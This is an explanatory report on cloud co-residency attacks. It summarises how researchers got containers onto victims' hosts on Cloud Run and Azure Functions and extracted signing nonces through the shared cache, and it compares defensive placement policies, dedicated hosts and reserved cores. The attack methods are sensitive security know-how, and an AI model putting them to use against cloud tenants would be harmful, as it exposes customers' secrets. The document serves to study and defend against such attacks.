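Other customers' programs made the cache difficult to watch. On Cloud Run, they accessed each section of the cache an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as background programs on a quiet test machine. With the best existing method, an attacker would have needed about 14.6 hours to prepare to watch the whole cache, but Cloud Run ended connections after an hour at most. The researchers developed a method that took 2.4 minutes.

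The researchers then had to find the section that the victim's code used. While the victim was signing, its code used that section at regular intervals, about 410,000 times a second, so they looked for this pattern, which the other tenants' activity did not have. When they knew roughly where to look, they found the section in 94% of attempts, after about six seconds on average.

The complete attack found a signal in 47 of 52 pairs of containers. Across ten signatures recorded from each of those 47 victims, it recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits and a mean of 68%, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time to reach the victim's host.

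An attacker might also use the regular rhythm as the missing co-residency check, by sending requests to the victim's service and looking for the rhythm on each host. But the containers in these tests shared a host from the start, so the results do not show how often an attacker would get a false alarm on hundreds of other hosts.

The researchers controlled the victims, chose software with a known weakness, and stopped at the nonces without calculating a private key. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many real services are vulnerable, but it shows that a short-lived container on a busy host can leave an attacker enough time to extract a secret.

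### Inferring the placement policy of Azure Functions

Azure Functions once ran different customers' code in the same VM. In *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms*, a study conducted mostly in 2017, Wang, Li and colleagues ran 500 functions from each of two accounts and found that 30% of the containers shared a VM with a container from the other account. By May 2018, Azure no longer put different tenants in the same VM. This improved isolation, but two tenants' VMs can still share a host, which is enough for a last-level cache attack.

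Shao and colleagues later studied Azure Functions using a general method for inferring a serverless platform's placement policy. An attacker first calls one function many times and records the host fingerprint each time, which produces a sequence such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. After the platform shuts down all the containers, the attacker calls the same function again, along with an identical copy under another name. Finally, the attacker calls versions that differ in some setting, such as the software packages they need.

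Comparing the sequences shows whether the platform reuses running containers, adds hosts when demand rises, and returns to the same hosts after a shutdown. It also shows whether the platform groups functions by account or by their settings.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated platforms with four known placement policies and identified the relevant features of each. One policy puts functions that need the same software package on the same host. Under that policy, an attacker who matched the victim's packages landed on the victim's host in almost every simulation, while two strategies designed for other policies never did.

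On the real Azure Functions, Shao and colleagues used the cheapest plan in a western US region. They found a policy quite different from Cloud Run's:

| Behaviour | Cloud Run | Azure Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts after all containers have shut down | Mostly the same ones | Different ones |
| Preference for certain hosts | By account | No sign of one by account, but functions in the same application stay together |
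| Hosts used by one busy function | Up to hundreds | At most four |
| What spreads an attacker's containers | Repeated high demand | Many separate applications |

They explain with a simple model why more functions help more than more requests. Suppose a platform with N hosts places each new function at random and then keeps using the same container. An attacker with k separate functions reaches a single victim host with probability

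1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

This has the same form as the reference probability for VMs. If the attacker instead sends k requests to one function, and the platform adds only one container per r requests, the exponent falls from k to k/r. With r = 100, for example, 6,400 requests to one function would give the attacker no better chance of co-residency than 64 separate functions would.

The researchers attacked a single function in one account from a second account with 64 applications of one function each. In five trials, the attacker's functions occupied 230 machines on average. They shared at least one machine with the victim in every trial, and 1.8 on average. All the Azure experiments together cost less than $25.

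Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The average of 1.8 machines is more informative. If the victim's function also used at most four machines, the attacker reached at least 45% of them on average. Random placement would cover 45% only if about 500 machines were available, and a typical Azure zone has at least 10,000 servers. Azure may therefore run these functions on a small part of its fleet, or its policy may place new functions together for some other reason.

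These results depend on the fingerprints, and the evidence for those is weaker than on Cloud Run, where Zhao and colleagues checked them with a covert channel. Shao and colleagues instead compared counter readings within 20 pairs of functions from the same application, which they expected to share a machine, and within 20 pairs from different applications. The readings were much closer in the same-application pairs. The researchers then treated two functions as co-resident if their readings differed by less than 100 million steps, or about 0.05 seconds at 2 GHz.

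This test could produce false matches. If Azure's VMs hide the host's counter, as Cloud Run's do, a reading shows when the VM started, so two VMs that started at almost the same moment could match without sharing a host. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar problem on AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless platform, where an older method based on boot times counted 940 VMs as 600. Shao and colleagues' narrow limit should make such coincidences rarer, but a covert channel would have given much stronger evidence.

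### How Google and Microsoft responded

Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to Google in early August 2023. Google classed the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft did not class the findings of Shao and colleagues as a vulnerability and said it already had defences against side channels. Neither paper mentions any resulting change to a placement policy.

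Google's classification makes some sense, because the attacker uses only features that every customer is allowed to use. The attack on Cloud Run is also conspicuous, because it starts thousands of containers that do almost nothing before shutting down. An abuse team could notice this and restrict the account, and the limits on new accounts already slow the attacker's preparation.

This approach also has limits, because some legitimate customers have sudden bursts of traffic and an attacker could imitate them or divide the work among several accounts. Azure Functions would be harder to monitor this way because 64 small applications are far less unusual than 4,800 containers.

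Microsoft's answer is harder to assess. Shao and colleagues correctly replied that defences against side channels do not address placement. But whether Azure's customers are in danger depends on how good those defences are. The paper does not describe them, and the team did not try to extract any data on Azure.

In their follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues carried out a type of cache attack on Cloud Run that, they note, Amazon dismissed as impractical in its EC2 security documentation. The *Rain* attack also showed that Google's defences were incomplete. When such a defence fails, the placement policy determines how many customers an attacker can reach before the provider fixes it. Microsoft could therefore reasonably decline to call the finding a vulnerability, but it had less reason to leave its placement policy unchanged.

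### Possible fixes and the lack of newer measurements

Providers can make the fingerprints useless by hiding the timestamp counter. This should add little overhead for containers inside VMs, because modern Intel and AMD processors can adjust the starting value and speed of the counter that a VM reads. The feature was designed for moving running VMs between hosts, but a provider could also use it to give every VM the same standard frequency.

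Ordinary containers are harder to protect because the operating system would have to intercept every reading of the counter. This would slow down programs that often need the exact time, such as some databases and financial systems. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that the Cassandra database's write latency on EC2 fell by 43% after it switched from a slower clock to reading the counter directly. A provider that blocked direct reads might slow some customers' programs similarly.

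Hiding the counter would also leave the placement policy unchanged. Attackers would find the policy harder to study, but once they knew it, they could launch their containers the same way without fingerprints. They could also still use a covert channel to find out which of their own containers shared a host. To make the launches less effective, a provider would have to change how it places containers, as Shao and colleagues propose with a scheduler called Double-Dip.

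No later study appears to have repeated the Cloud Run experiments, so it is unclear whether Google still uses the placement policy that Zhao and colleagues inferred. Google could have changed it for security or efficiency without announcing it.

Even less is known about AWS Lambda. Wang and colleagues tested it for a week by running functions from two accounts at the same time. One function wrote a random amount of data to disk, and the other checked whether its own VM's disk statistics had changed by that amount. They never found functions from different accounts in the same VM, although functions from the same account did share VMs.

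That test could not detect when two VMs shared a host. Since 2018, Amazon has run Lambda functions in Firecracker, a system of very small VMs designed to run many functions safely on the same hardware. Different customers' functions can therefore share a host on Lambda too, but there seem to be no published measurements of how easily an attacker could get onto the same host as a particular function.

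## Placement policies designed to separate attackers from victims

A provider can try to keep attackers off a victim's host by making placement hard to predict or by limiting how many other customers each customer ever shares a host with. These approaches conflict because unpredictable placement keeps placing customers on hosts with others they haven't shared with before.

### What random placement can and cannot do

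If a provider chose a host at random for every VM, an attacker would gain nothing by launching soon after the victim or by copying the victim's settings. The attacker could still raise the chance of sharing the victim's host by launching more VMs. On average, *a* launches reach a share 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*a* of *N* hosts. On 1,000 hosts, 1,000 launches would reach about 630 hosts, and 2,300 launches would reach about 900.

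Shao and colleagues saw this effect when they simulated serverless platforms. Their trial calls to a random scheduler reached 981 of 1,000 servers. Three attack strategies designed for other schedulers all worked about equally well against the random one, and the researchers concluded that full randomness is unsafe. But that conclusion depends on the number of hosts and the price of a launch. Covering tens of thousands of hosts is much harder for someone renting VMs than for someone starting nearly free containers.

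A provider can also randomise only the timing of placement. In *Co-location Resistant Strategy with Full Resources Optimization*, Berrima, Nasr and Ben Rajeb (2016) proposed holding new requests in a queue until it fills, then placing them in random order. An attacker who launches at the same moment as the victim can no longer count on the provider handling the two requests together. Customers' VMs start more slowly, but the provider needs no extra hosts. The queue would not have stopped the attackers on EC2 in 2015, who were most successful when they launched hours after the victim.

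### Placement as a contest with an attacker

*Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (Azar, Kamara and colleagues, 2014) formally models placement as online bin packing, where the provider must place each VM without knowing what will come next. It assumes that some of the VMs belong to an adversary who is trying to share a host with a target. The placement policy has to keep the adversary's chances low without wasting too many hosts.

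Ordinary bin packing counts the bins used, which is a poor measure of a cloud's costs because the provider can switch off hosts once their VMs shut down. Azar and colleagues therefore introduced a new measure of efficiency. *Secure virtual machine placement in cloud data centers* (Agarwal and Ta, 2019) explains that costs depend on how long each host stays on.

The policy keeps a fixed number of hosts, λ, open to new VMs and places each VM on one of them at random. When a host is full enough, the provider closes it and opens an empty one. While the victim's host is open, each VM the attacker launches has a 1 in λ chance of landing there. After the host closes, the attacker cannot place a VM on it unless a VM leaves and the provider reopens it. A larger λ gives better protection but leaves more hosts partly empty.

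Because the placement policy only lowers the odds of co-residency, Azar and colleagues combined it with cryptography in *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds*. They split a customer's computation among several VMs, so that an attacker can recover the secret only by sharing a host with every one of them. If an attacker had an independent 40% chance of sharing a host with each of five VMs, the chance of doing so with all five would be about 1%. Their main result is that the placement policy meets the paper's strong definitions of security when customers split their secrets this way, so the result does not cover ordinary software that keeps a whole key in one VM.

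Agarwal and Ta simulated the policy on records of real Azure VMs and found that it used hosts less efficiently than giving every customer separate hosts. They kept at least 5% of 16,990 hosts open, or about 850. The 16,990 figure assumed one host for every VM running at the busiest moment, although each host could hold many VMs. If the running VMs had the same mix of sizes as the full set, about 1,400 hosts would have been enough. A smaller λ would have wasted less capacity and given less protection, so the simulation does not establish the fewest extra hosts the policy needs.

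### Keeping customers with the same neighbours

The alternative is sticky placement, which keeps placing a customer's VMs on the same hosts or beside the same neighbours. Suppose 5% of customers are attackers and every VM shares its host with two other customers. A customer who launches 50 VMs, each beside two new neighbours, has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding every attacker. If all 50 VMs have the same two neighbours, the chance is 90%.

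The remaining 10% of customers regularly share a host with an attacker. Lindemann (2023) points out in *How to hide your VM from the big bad wolf?* that an attacker who has shared a host with a victim once under such a policy can reliably do so again. A provider could prevent this by varying its placements, but this would expose customers to more strangers.

In *Security Games for Virtual Machine Allocation in Cloud Computing* (2013), Han, Alpcan and colleagues modelled the conflict between attacker and provider as a game. They found that a provider does better by choosing at random from a pool of policies than by always using the same one. In *Using virtual machine allocation policies to defend against co-resident attacks* (2015), Han, Chan and colleagues described a policy called "previously selected servers first" (PSSF). It divides the hosts into groups and fills one group before opening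 the next. Within the open groups, it sends a new VM to a host that the same customer uses or has used before. If none of those hosts has room, it picks one of the least crowded hosts.

Agarwal and Ta's "previously co-located users first" (PCUF) policy tracks which customers have shared a host, not which hosts a customer has used, because the other customers on a host may all have changed since last week. A new customer's first VM goes to a random host with room. Later VMs can go only to hosts where the customer has previously shared a host with every other customer now present. If no such host exists, the provider opens an empty one.

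Two customers therefore meet only if one lands beside the other when launching a first VM. If each newcomer lands beside two others, customers meet four others on average, two at their own first launch and two who arrive later. Agarwal and Ta calculate that with 100 customers, 10 of them malicious, about 67% of the honest customers would never meet an attacker.

Lindemann's "known users" policy (KU) relaxes this rule to use fewer hosts. It places a customer's new VM on the host with the highest proportion of users who have already been co-located with that customer, and opens an empty host only when no host in use has room.

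Lindemann compared these and other policies by replaying 30 days of Azure records from 2019, with about 2.7 million VMs and 6,687 customers. In each of 50 runs, he labelled a random 5% of the customers malicious and counted how many of the others never shared a host with one:

| Policy | Average hosts switched on | Processor cores in use | Customers never exposed | VMs never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
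| Tightest fit | 3,787 | 91% | 7% | 59% |
| Random choice among hosts in use | 4,264 | 81% | 8% | 63% |
| Azar and colleagues, 5% of hosts open | 7,167 | 48% | 12% | 76% |
| PSSF, groups of 5% of hosts | 4,154 | 83% | 20% | 85% |
| PSSF, groups of 20% of hosts | 6,164 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| PCUF | 4,580 | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| KU | 3,944 | 88% | 45% | 75% |
| Separate hosts for every customer | 5,231 | 66% | 100% | 100% |

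PCUF protected 84% of customers and needed 21% more hosts than the tightest fit, while KU protected 45% and needed only 4% more. The policies' records help explain the gap in protection. By the end of a run, the average customer had shared a host with about four others under PCUF and about 44 under KU.

Policies can rank differently in the last two columns. PSSF with small groups protected more individual VMs than KU but fewer than half as many customers. The share of customers protected matters more to a customer whose VMs all hold the same key, since one exposed VM is enough to lose the key. That measure understates the protection offered by the policy of Azar and colleagues, whose split secrets are meant to survive the exposure of some VMs.

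PSSF also became less effective over time. With small groups, almost none of the VMs launched in the first days shared a host with a malicious customer's VM, but by the end of the month about 20% of new ones did. With large groups, PSSF needed more hosts than complete separation, which leaves little reason to use it.

Sharing hosts under PCUF saved only about 12% compared with complete separation. But the simulated hosts had just 32 cores, and separating small customers would waste more capacity on larger hosts. Even KU's extra 4% would be expensive for a large provider, given how much Hadary and colleagues expect Azure to save from a 1% reduction in fragmentation.

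### Moving VMs before a secret leaks

All these policies choose a host once and leave the VM there. *Nomad* (Moon, Sekar and Reiter, 2015) instead moves some of the VMs at the start of each time period, or epoch. Customers will still sometimes share a host with an attacker, but the moves are meant to limit how long they do. The provider does not need to know who is malicious or which side channel an attacker might use.

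Moon and colleagues assume that a victim leaks information at a constant rate while it shares a host with an attacker. They add up the leakage between every pair of customers over a sliding window of recent epochs. Leakage also accumulates across attacking VMs that work together and across victim VMs that hold the same secret. In one example with three attacking VMs and two victim VMs, the cooperation and the shared secret together triple the leakage.

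For the defence to work, the window must be too short for an attacker to steal the secret even by staying beside the victim throughout:

K × Δ × D ≤ P

D is the length of an epoch and Δ is the number of epochs in the window. P is the shorter of the time needed to steal the secret and the time until the customer replaces it. K is the leakage rate, which is effectively 1 for a single attacking VM and higher when attackers cooperate.

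The researchers use the example of an attack that took six hours to extract a 457-bit key, or 1.27 bits a minute. They suggest a window of ten 30-minute epochs. An attacker who stayed beside the victim for all five hours would get about 381 bits. This limit is adequate only if the key is safe until the last bit leaks, but attackers can sometimes calculate a key from part of it. The window also excludes older leaks, which is safe only if customers replace their keys.

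Moving VMs at random would be counterproductive. In a simulation with 20 hosts, random moves led to substantially more leakage than Nomad's moves did, because every move can put a VM on the same host as a new attacker. Nomad therefore compares moves to free slots and swaps between VMs. It chooses the option that reduces total leakage the most, and repeats this until it has used up a fixed budget, which was 15% in the experiments.

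Finding the best set of moves took more than a day for 40 hosts. Nomad took about 0.015 seconds and came close to the best result in the smaller simulation, where the researchers could calculate it. It could handle about 1,500 hosts within their one-minute target, so a larger cloud would have to be divided into clusters.

Moving a VM took 0.9 to 1.5 seconds in the researchers' own small cloud. They ran copies of a wiki site on it and moved VMs every four minutes. The sites completed about as many requests as before, apart from somewhat lower throughput in the slowest intervals. A large sorting job also took no longer than usual. Customers could exempt VMs that had to stay up, such as the one distributing a website's traffic.

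These VMs had at most 2 GB of memory, and larger ones would take longer to copy. A provider that moved 15% of its VMs every 30 minutes would also move each VM about seven times a day on average.

Moon and colleagues acknowledge that Nomad cannot stop an attack that finishes within one epoch. They mention attacks that took two or three minutes, and would shorten the epoch to 30 seconds to counter them, although this would reduce performance. The 2024 attack on Cloud Run took 19 seconds on average once the containers shared a host, so even a 30-second epoch would have been too long. The *Rain* attack, which took an average of 15 hours, is closer to what Nomad was designed to limit.

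### Double-Dip

Double-Dip, the scheduler that Shao and colleagues proposed after their attack on Azure Functions, applies sticky placement to serverless platforms. When a customer's function needs a server, the scheduler follows these steps:

1. It looks for a server that already runs something for the same customer and has enough room. If it finds one, it puts the function there.
2. Otherwise, it counts the different customers on each server and chooses the server with the fewest that has enough room.
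3. If that server has no room for the function, it keeps looking until it finds one that does.

The researchers simulated 100 servers with one victim function and 5 to 50 attacker accounts, each making ten attempts. They compared Double-Dip with Helper, a scheduler they had modelled on Cloud Run, and averaged 1,000 runs. The last column is calculated from the random placement formula:

| Attacker accounts | Helper | Double-Dip | One random server per account |
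|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 20.3% | 18.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 30.6% | 39.5% |

Double-Dip did about as well as a policy that gave each account one random server and sent all ten attempts there. This suggests that Double-Dip worked mainly by making repeated attempts from one account useless. An attacker with more accounts still got more chances.

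Shao and colleagues do not say how many other customers the simulation included. There were presumably some, since otherwise the scheduler could have given each of the 51 accounts its own server. The number matters because Double-Dip can separate customers only while it has lightly used servers to put them on.

The paper's proof that Double-Dip minimizes overlap between customers shows only that each placement is the best choice at that moment, which does not guarantee the least overlap overall. For example, the scheduler might place a new customer beside one who later outgrows the server and spills onto another customer's server. A different placement could have avoided this, but which customers will grow cannot be known at placement time.

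A test on a real cluster of 50 machines measured the schedulers' performance penalty by counting warm starts, in which a request goes to a server that has already run the same function and can therefore start it quickly. Helper had the most warm starts and Double-Dip came second, ahead of the scheduler from OpenWhisk, an open-source platform. With 50 customers and 5,000 requests, the gap between Helper and Double-Dip was only 0.39%. The test did not measure how many servers each scheduler kept busy, which was the main source of overhead for the simulated VM policies.

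### Extra accounts and quotas

Policies that track customers work only if the provider can tell customers apart. PCUF places each new account at random, so an attacker can keep reaching new victims by opening more accounts. When Lindemann simulated an attacker who launched every VM from the same account, PCUF protected essentially everyone. When the attacker used a new account for each round of launches, PCUF's protection dropped sharply. KU and PSSF with small groups also became less effective, to varying degrees.

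In one of these tests, the attacker launched one VM every hour, and in another, ten VMs every ten hours. Both attackers launched the same number of VMs, but the second needed only a tenth as many accounts because each attacker used one new account per round. The policies that track customers tended to protect more people against the second attacker.

In Nomad, Moon and colleagues similarly rule out cooperation between accounts, because there is a real barrier to opening one, such as needing a verified credit card. If an attacker does split the work among several accounts, Nomad still limits the leakage between any two customers, but not the total the attacker learns.

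Account quotas cap the number of VMs or containers each account can run at once, and they work well with sticky placement. If a cloud with 10,000 hosts places VMs at random, an attacker needs about 6,930 VMs for an even chance of sharing a host with a single victim. With a quota of 20 running VMs per account, the attacker needs about 350 accounts to run them all at once. If sticky placement also kept each account's VMs on one host, the attacker would need about 6,930 accounts.

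Low quotas also restrict honest customers who need to grow, and an attacker can still open more accounts. Lindemann suggests that providers check identities thoroughly and either refuse a second sign-up by the same person or treat both accounts as one. This would make new accounts harder to open, but attackers could still use stolen identities or hijacked accounts.

A provider could also try to identify attackers by their behaviour. Agarwal and Ta simulated a detector that labelled customers as malicious or benign, and kept the two groups on separate hosts. A perfect detector prevented all exposure. An imperfect one left missed attackers among honest customers and put wrongly flagged customers beside real attackers.

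The simulations by Lindemann and by Agarwal and Ta were based on real customers' VMs, but there were no real attackers to model. They also treated all hosts as identical, whereas a real provider must match VMs to particular hardware and often has fewer hosts to choose from. No published study seems to have tested any of these policies against attackers on a large public cloud.

### What providers say about their own policies

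Google's engineers present their scheduler mainly as a way to use hosts efficiently. The Azure engineers' account of their allocation service does not describe a rule for keeping a customer's VMs away from those of strangers. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (2023) describes a later upgrade to the Azure service that predicts how long each VM will run. The stated purpose of the upgrade is to pack VMs more tightly.

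Microsoft probably knew about the security research, because Ishai Menache worked on both the 2014 model by Azar and colleagues and the 2020 description of Azure's service. According to Hadary and colleagues, the service separates its placement policy from the system that carries it out, so Azure could probably add a rule about past neighbours without rebuilding that system. The need for extra hosts seems a more likely obstacle than the engineering work. Azure may also have security rules that it has not published.

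Amazon documents that EC2 spreads a customer's VMs across different hardware to protect against hardware failures, not attackers. Outsiders have measured other placement patterns on EC2 and Cloud Run that resemble these defences, but cannot tell whether the providers introduced them for security.

Cloud Run's use of preferred hosts comes closest to the sticky policies in the research, but an attacker could reach other hosts by creating high demand. A policy designed for security would have to keep an account's containers together even under heavy demand, or place them on empty hosts.

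## Dedicated hosts and reserved cores

A customer with a dedicated host doesn't need to worry about how the provider places other customers' VMs. Ristenpart and colleagues considered avoiding shared hosts the only foolproof defence. Blocking side channels directly would work only if the provider had found all of them, and in 2009 researchers were still discovering new ones. Providers now sell dedicated hosts. On shared hosts, some also prevent customers from sharing processor cores, which is cheaper than giving each customer a whole machine.

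### The cost of idle capacity

Ristenpart and colleagues argued that an unshared host need not be expensive. A customer can fill one host before starting on the next, so only the last one has idle space. With optimal packing, the customer would never pay for more than one machine's worth of unused capacity, which is very little for a customer who fills hundreds.

One of Google Cloud's N2 servers has 80 virtual processors, enough for 40 VMs of the smallest size allowed on a dedicated server. All the VMs on a dedicated server must belong to the same family. Azure has the same rule, according to Microsoft's *A dedicated physical server to host your Azure VMs*.

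The table assumes that every host holds 40 VMs and that a customer with three families divides its VMs about equally among them:

| Customer's VMs | Capacity used (hosts) | Hosts needed, one family | Hosts needed, three families | Three families, each with a spare host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

With one family, the waste is always less than one host, as the researchers predicted. With several, the waste can approach one host per family, and a customer who spreads each family over three zones could waste three times that. In the last column, the customer with 1,000 VMs pays for 20% more capacity than it uses, while the customer with ten pays for 24 times what it uses.

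Google sets aside one spare host for every 20 or fewer hosts, at the customer's expense, only if the customer wants its VMs to stay on a fixed group of hosts during maintenance. Otherwise, Google moves the VMs to another dedicated host, and it replaces hosts that fail. A customer with ten VMs on one host still loses all ten at once if that host fails.

The example also uses small VMs that fill a host exactly. If each VM took up 60% of a host, the customer would need a separate one for every VM and leave 40% of each host idle.

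In Lindemann's simulation of Azure, a rough guide to the effect across a whole cloud, giving every customer separate hosts required 38% more hosts than the tightest packing. This was about 1,440 extra hosts for 6,687 customers, far fewer than one each, probably in part because many customers did not run VMs all month.

### What the providers sell

Amazon introduced Dedicated Instances in March 2011, 16 months after Ristenpart and colleagues presented their paper. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2011), a trade publication, Amazon's Jeff Barr wrote that customers had asked for hardware isolation to be sure no other company was running on the same host. The researchers had expected customers with strong privacy requirements to ask for this.

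Providers have promoted the later products at least as much for other reasons. AWS Insider's *AWS Adds Dedicated Host Servers* (2015) described Amazon's Dedicated Hosts as useful for regulatory compliance and for saving money on software licences, some of which depend on the number of processors in a particular server. Microsoft gave similar reasons when it announced Azure Dedicated Host.

| Product | Announced | Who can use the server |
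|---|---|---|
| Amazon Dedicated Instances | March 2011 | One AWS account |
| Amazon Dedicated Hosts | November 2015 | One AWS account, plus any others the customer chooses |
| Azure isolated VM sizes (E64i series) | March 2018 | One VM |
| Google sole-tenant nodes | June 2018 | One project, plus others in the same organisation if the customer allows it |
| Azure Dedicated Host | August 2019 | One Azure subscription |

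Dedicated Instances do not share a server with VMs from other accounts, even accounts on the same bill, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. But they may share one with ordinary VMs from the same account.

With a Dedicated Host, the customer rents the whole server, can choose which VMs run on it and can let other accounts use it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* lists no security difference between Dedicated Hosts and Dedicated Instances. The choice mainly affects control, licensing and cost.

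Google's guarantee applies to a project, which is a grouping of a customer's resources. A customer can share a group of sole-tenant nodes with selected projects or the whole organisation. On Azure, the corresponding unit is a subscription, and each dedicated host is tied to one subscription, according to Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation*.

An isolated size is an ordinary Azure VM that is large enough to have a server to itself. The guarantee lasts only as long as Microsoft keeps the hardware. According to Microsoft's *Virtual machine isolation in Azure*, four of the current sizes will retire on 31 March 2027. Some older sizes remained on sale after losing their isolation. Microsoft gives 12 months' notice, but a customer who misses it could end up on a shared server without any interruption to alert them.

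### Prices

Shao and colleagues put the cheapest dedicated servers at $323 a month on AWS and $444 on Azure. Running the same workload on the providers' serverless platforms would cost $17 and $33, so a dedicated server was about 19 times as expensive on AWS and 13 times as expensive on Azure. The gap would be smaller for a customer whose VMs are busy all day, because serverless customers pay only for what they use.

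These are minimum prices, and a large server costs much more. When Azure Dedicated Host launched, a server with up to 64 virtual processors cost $4.055 an hour, or about $2,960 a month, according to ITPro's *Microsoft launches dedicated host service alongside licensing changes*. Customers who commit to a server for one or three years pay less, and Amazon discounts reserved Dedicated Hosts by up to 70%.

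Amazon prices Dedicated Instances differently. According to Caylent's *Dedicated Hosts vs. Dedicated Instances on AWS*, a customer pays a flat $2 an hour for each region where it uses them, plus about 10% more than the normal price of each VM. If a VM normally costs $0.10 an hour, one dedicated VM costs $2.11 an hour, and a thousand cost $112 instead of $100. The flat fee alone comes to about $1,460 a month, so a customer with one small VM would pay less by renting the cheapest Dedicated Host.

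Google charges for all the processors and memory on a sole-tenant node, plus a premium, however many VMs the customer runs there. Azure also charges for the whole host.

Isolation can cost nothing extra when a VM takes up a whole server. Microsoft priced its isolated E64i sizes the same as the equivalent shared sizes. Each of Google's A3 Mega nodes has eight H100 GPUs and holds only one VM, so a customer who rents that VM shares the server with no one else.

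### Sharing a host but not a core

Most customers stay on shared hosts, where their protection depends on how the provider divides the hardware. Amazon has documented this in the most detail. AWS (2024) describes Nitro, the platform under every EC2 VM type introduced since the start of 2018, as a small hypervisor combined with special hardware that handles storage and network traffic.

For most VM types, Nitro reserves whole processor cores and a fixed part of memory for each VM for as long as it runs on the host. Many cores can run two threads at once, which would let two customers use the same core simultaneously. Amazon prevents this by giving even the smallest VM both threads of a core. VMs with reserved cores also don't share the small level 1 and level 2 caches, because each core has its own.

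There are two exceptions. Amazon's cheaper burstable VMs, such as the T3 type, are for programs that are idle much of the time, and two of these VMs may take turns on one core. According to AWS, the hypervisor clears everything the first VM left in the core before the second one runs. On the A1 type, the level 2 cache is also the last-level cache, so different customers' VMs share it.

AWS concludes that its design offers "very strong mitigations against the possibility of practical side-channel attacks". It argues that most known attacks on processors needed a shared core, usually to read the level 1 cache, and that EC2 removes this opportunity.

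This reasoning is sound for attacks on a core's private caches but weaker for the last-level cache. VMs of some sizes can share parts of that cache at different times, and a neighbour can still detect what the victim has evicted. Zhao and colleagues attacked Cloud Run this way, which is a reason to doubt that separate cores are enough, though they did not test EC2.

In June 2026, Amazon made a further protection, the Nitro Isolation Engine, available on VMs that use its Graviton5 processor. This small program controls all access to a VM's memory and processor state. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs establishing that one VM cannot read or change another's private data through the operations covered.

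The proofs are much stronger evidence than testing because they cover every possible sequence of those operations. But they assume that the hardware behaves correctly, as Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The properties Amazon lists also do not include the time a VM takes to read its own data from a shared cache, which is what a cache attack measures.

Azure's hypervisor has a similar set of defences called HyperClear. It keeps different VMs from sharing a core's private resources, separates the memory that each virtual processor can reach, and removes sensitive data from the hypervisor's memory. Microsoft acknowledges that timing can still leak some information between VMs that compete for the same hardware.

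Microsoft says the remaining risk is small, partly because Azure's standard encryption libraries access the cache in the same pattern whatever the key is, which removes the signal a cache attack needs. This does not protect customers who use other software. Microsoft also says every server has at least eight cores, so other VMs add noise.

Microsoft also argues that its placement policy is "nearly impossible to predict". This is less convincing, because successful co-residency launches on Azure in 2015 and later on Azure Functions showed that an attacker doesn't have to predict the exact host.

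Microsoft adds that services which keep creating new VMs are harder to find because their placement becomes more random. Random placement makes a particular VM harder to follow, but it also exposes the customer to more of the cloud's other tenants.

Google seems to have published less about how it divides cores among customers. Google Cloud's *About VM tenancy* confirms that ordinary VMs may share a server with VMs from other projects. The *Rain* attack showed that the isolation between them has not always held.

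### What neighbours can still detect

Reserved cores and dedicated hosts leave different resources shared between customers:

| Resource | Shared host with reserved cores | Dedicated host |
|---|---|---|
| Cores and their private caches | Separate | Separate |
| Last-level cache | Shared by some VMs | Separate |
| Memory bus | Shared | Separate |
| Server's network connection | Shared | Separate |
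| Data centre network and remote storage | Shared | Shared |

Reserved cores stop attacks that need a shared core, like the 2009 keystroke experiment, but an attacker can still get a VM onto the victim's host and confirm that the two share it. The cache test that the WPI team used on EC2 needs only a shared last-level cache. The memory-bus test, if it still works on current processors, needs only a shared host.

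EC2 customers can avoid sharing the last-level cache without paying for a dedicated host. On a typical two-processor Intel server, a VM half the size of the largest one fills a whole processor, including its last-level cache. Customers can check this because EC2 exposes the processor and cache layout to each VM.

An attacker on the other processor might still detect such a VM with the memory-bus test. The attacker could then confirm that they share a host, but would have no shared cache through which to steal a key.

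On a dedicated host, all these checks fail for outsiders because they cannot place a VM there, however many they launch.

### What a dedicated host does not stop

Dedicated hosts still depend on the provider's control plane, the software that takes customers' requests and starts, stops and moves their VMs. On Azure, a request to stop a VM passes through several services before it reaches an agent on the host. Microsoft gives each service its own credentials and as few permissions as possible, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot easily control the next. A serious flaw in this chain could still let an attacker tamper with a VM without sharing its host.

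A hypervisor flaw is less dangerous on a dedicated host. On a shared host, an attacker who breaks out of a VM may be able to take over other customers' VMs. A dedicated host runs only one customer's VMs, so the attacker would first have to get into one of those.

A customer using a dedicated host may still have data on shared equipment. Amazon's standard network disks, EBS volumes, do not run on single-tenant hardware even when they are attached to a Dedicated Instance. Microsoft says Azure's dedicated hosts use the same network and underlying storage as Azure's other hosts. A dedicated host does not prevent interference or flaws in those shared systems, though encryption protects the contents of stored data and messages.

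Some managed services are not available on dedicated hosts. Amazon's Dedicated Hosts do not support RDS, its managed database service, so a customer could isolate a web server and still keep the server's data in a database on shared hardware.

A dedicated host does not protect against an attacker who is already inside the tenant. Someone with a stolen password may be able to start a VM on the customer's host. The risk grows if the customer shares the host with other accounts or with every project in a large organisation.

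If a company runs code for its own users on a dedicated host, those users can still attack each other, because the provider treats all of them as one tenant. Google lets customers keep sensitive VMs on separate hosts from the rest, but each separate group can leave another host partly empty.

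## Finding a victim's model on shared GPU servers

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually runs several copies of it, called replicas, on a group of GPU servers called an inference cluster (inference means using a trained model to answer requests). A replica can occupy part of a GPU, a whole GPU or several. All replicas of a model hold the same weights, the numbers set during training, so an attacker who wants to copy the model needs to reach only one of them. Spying on a particular user requires reaching the replica that handles that user's requests.

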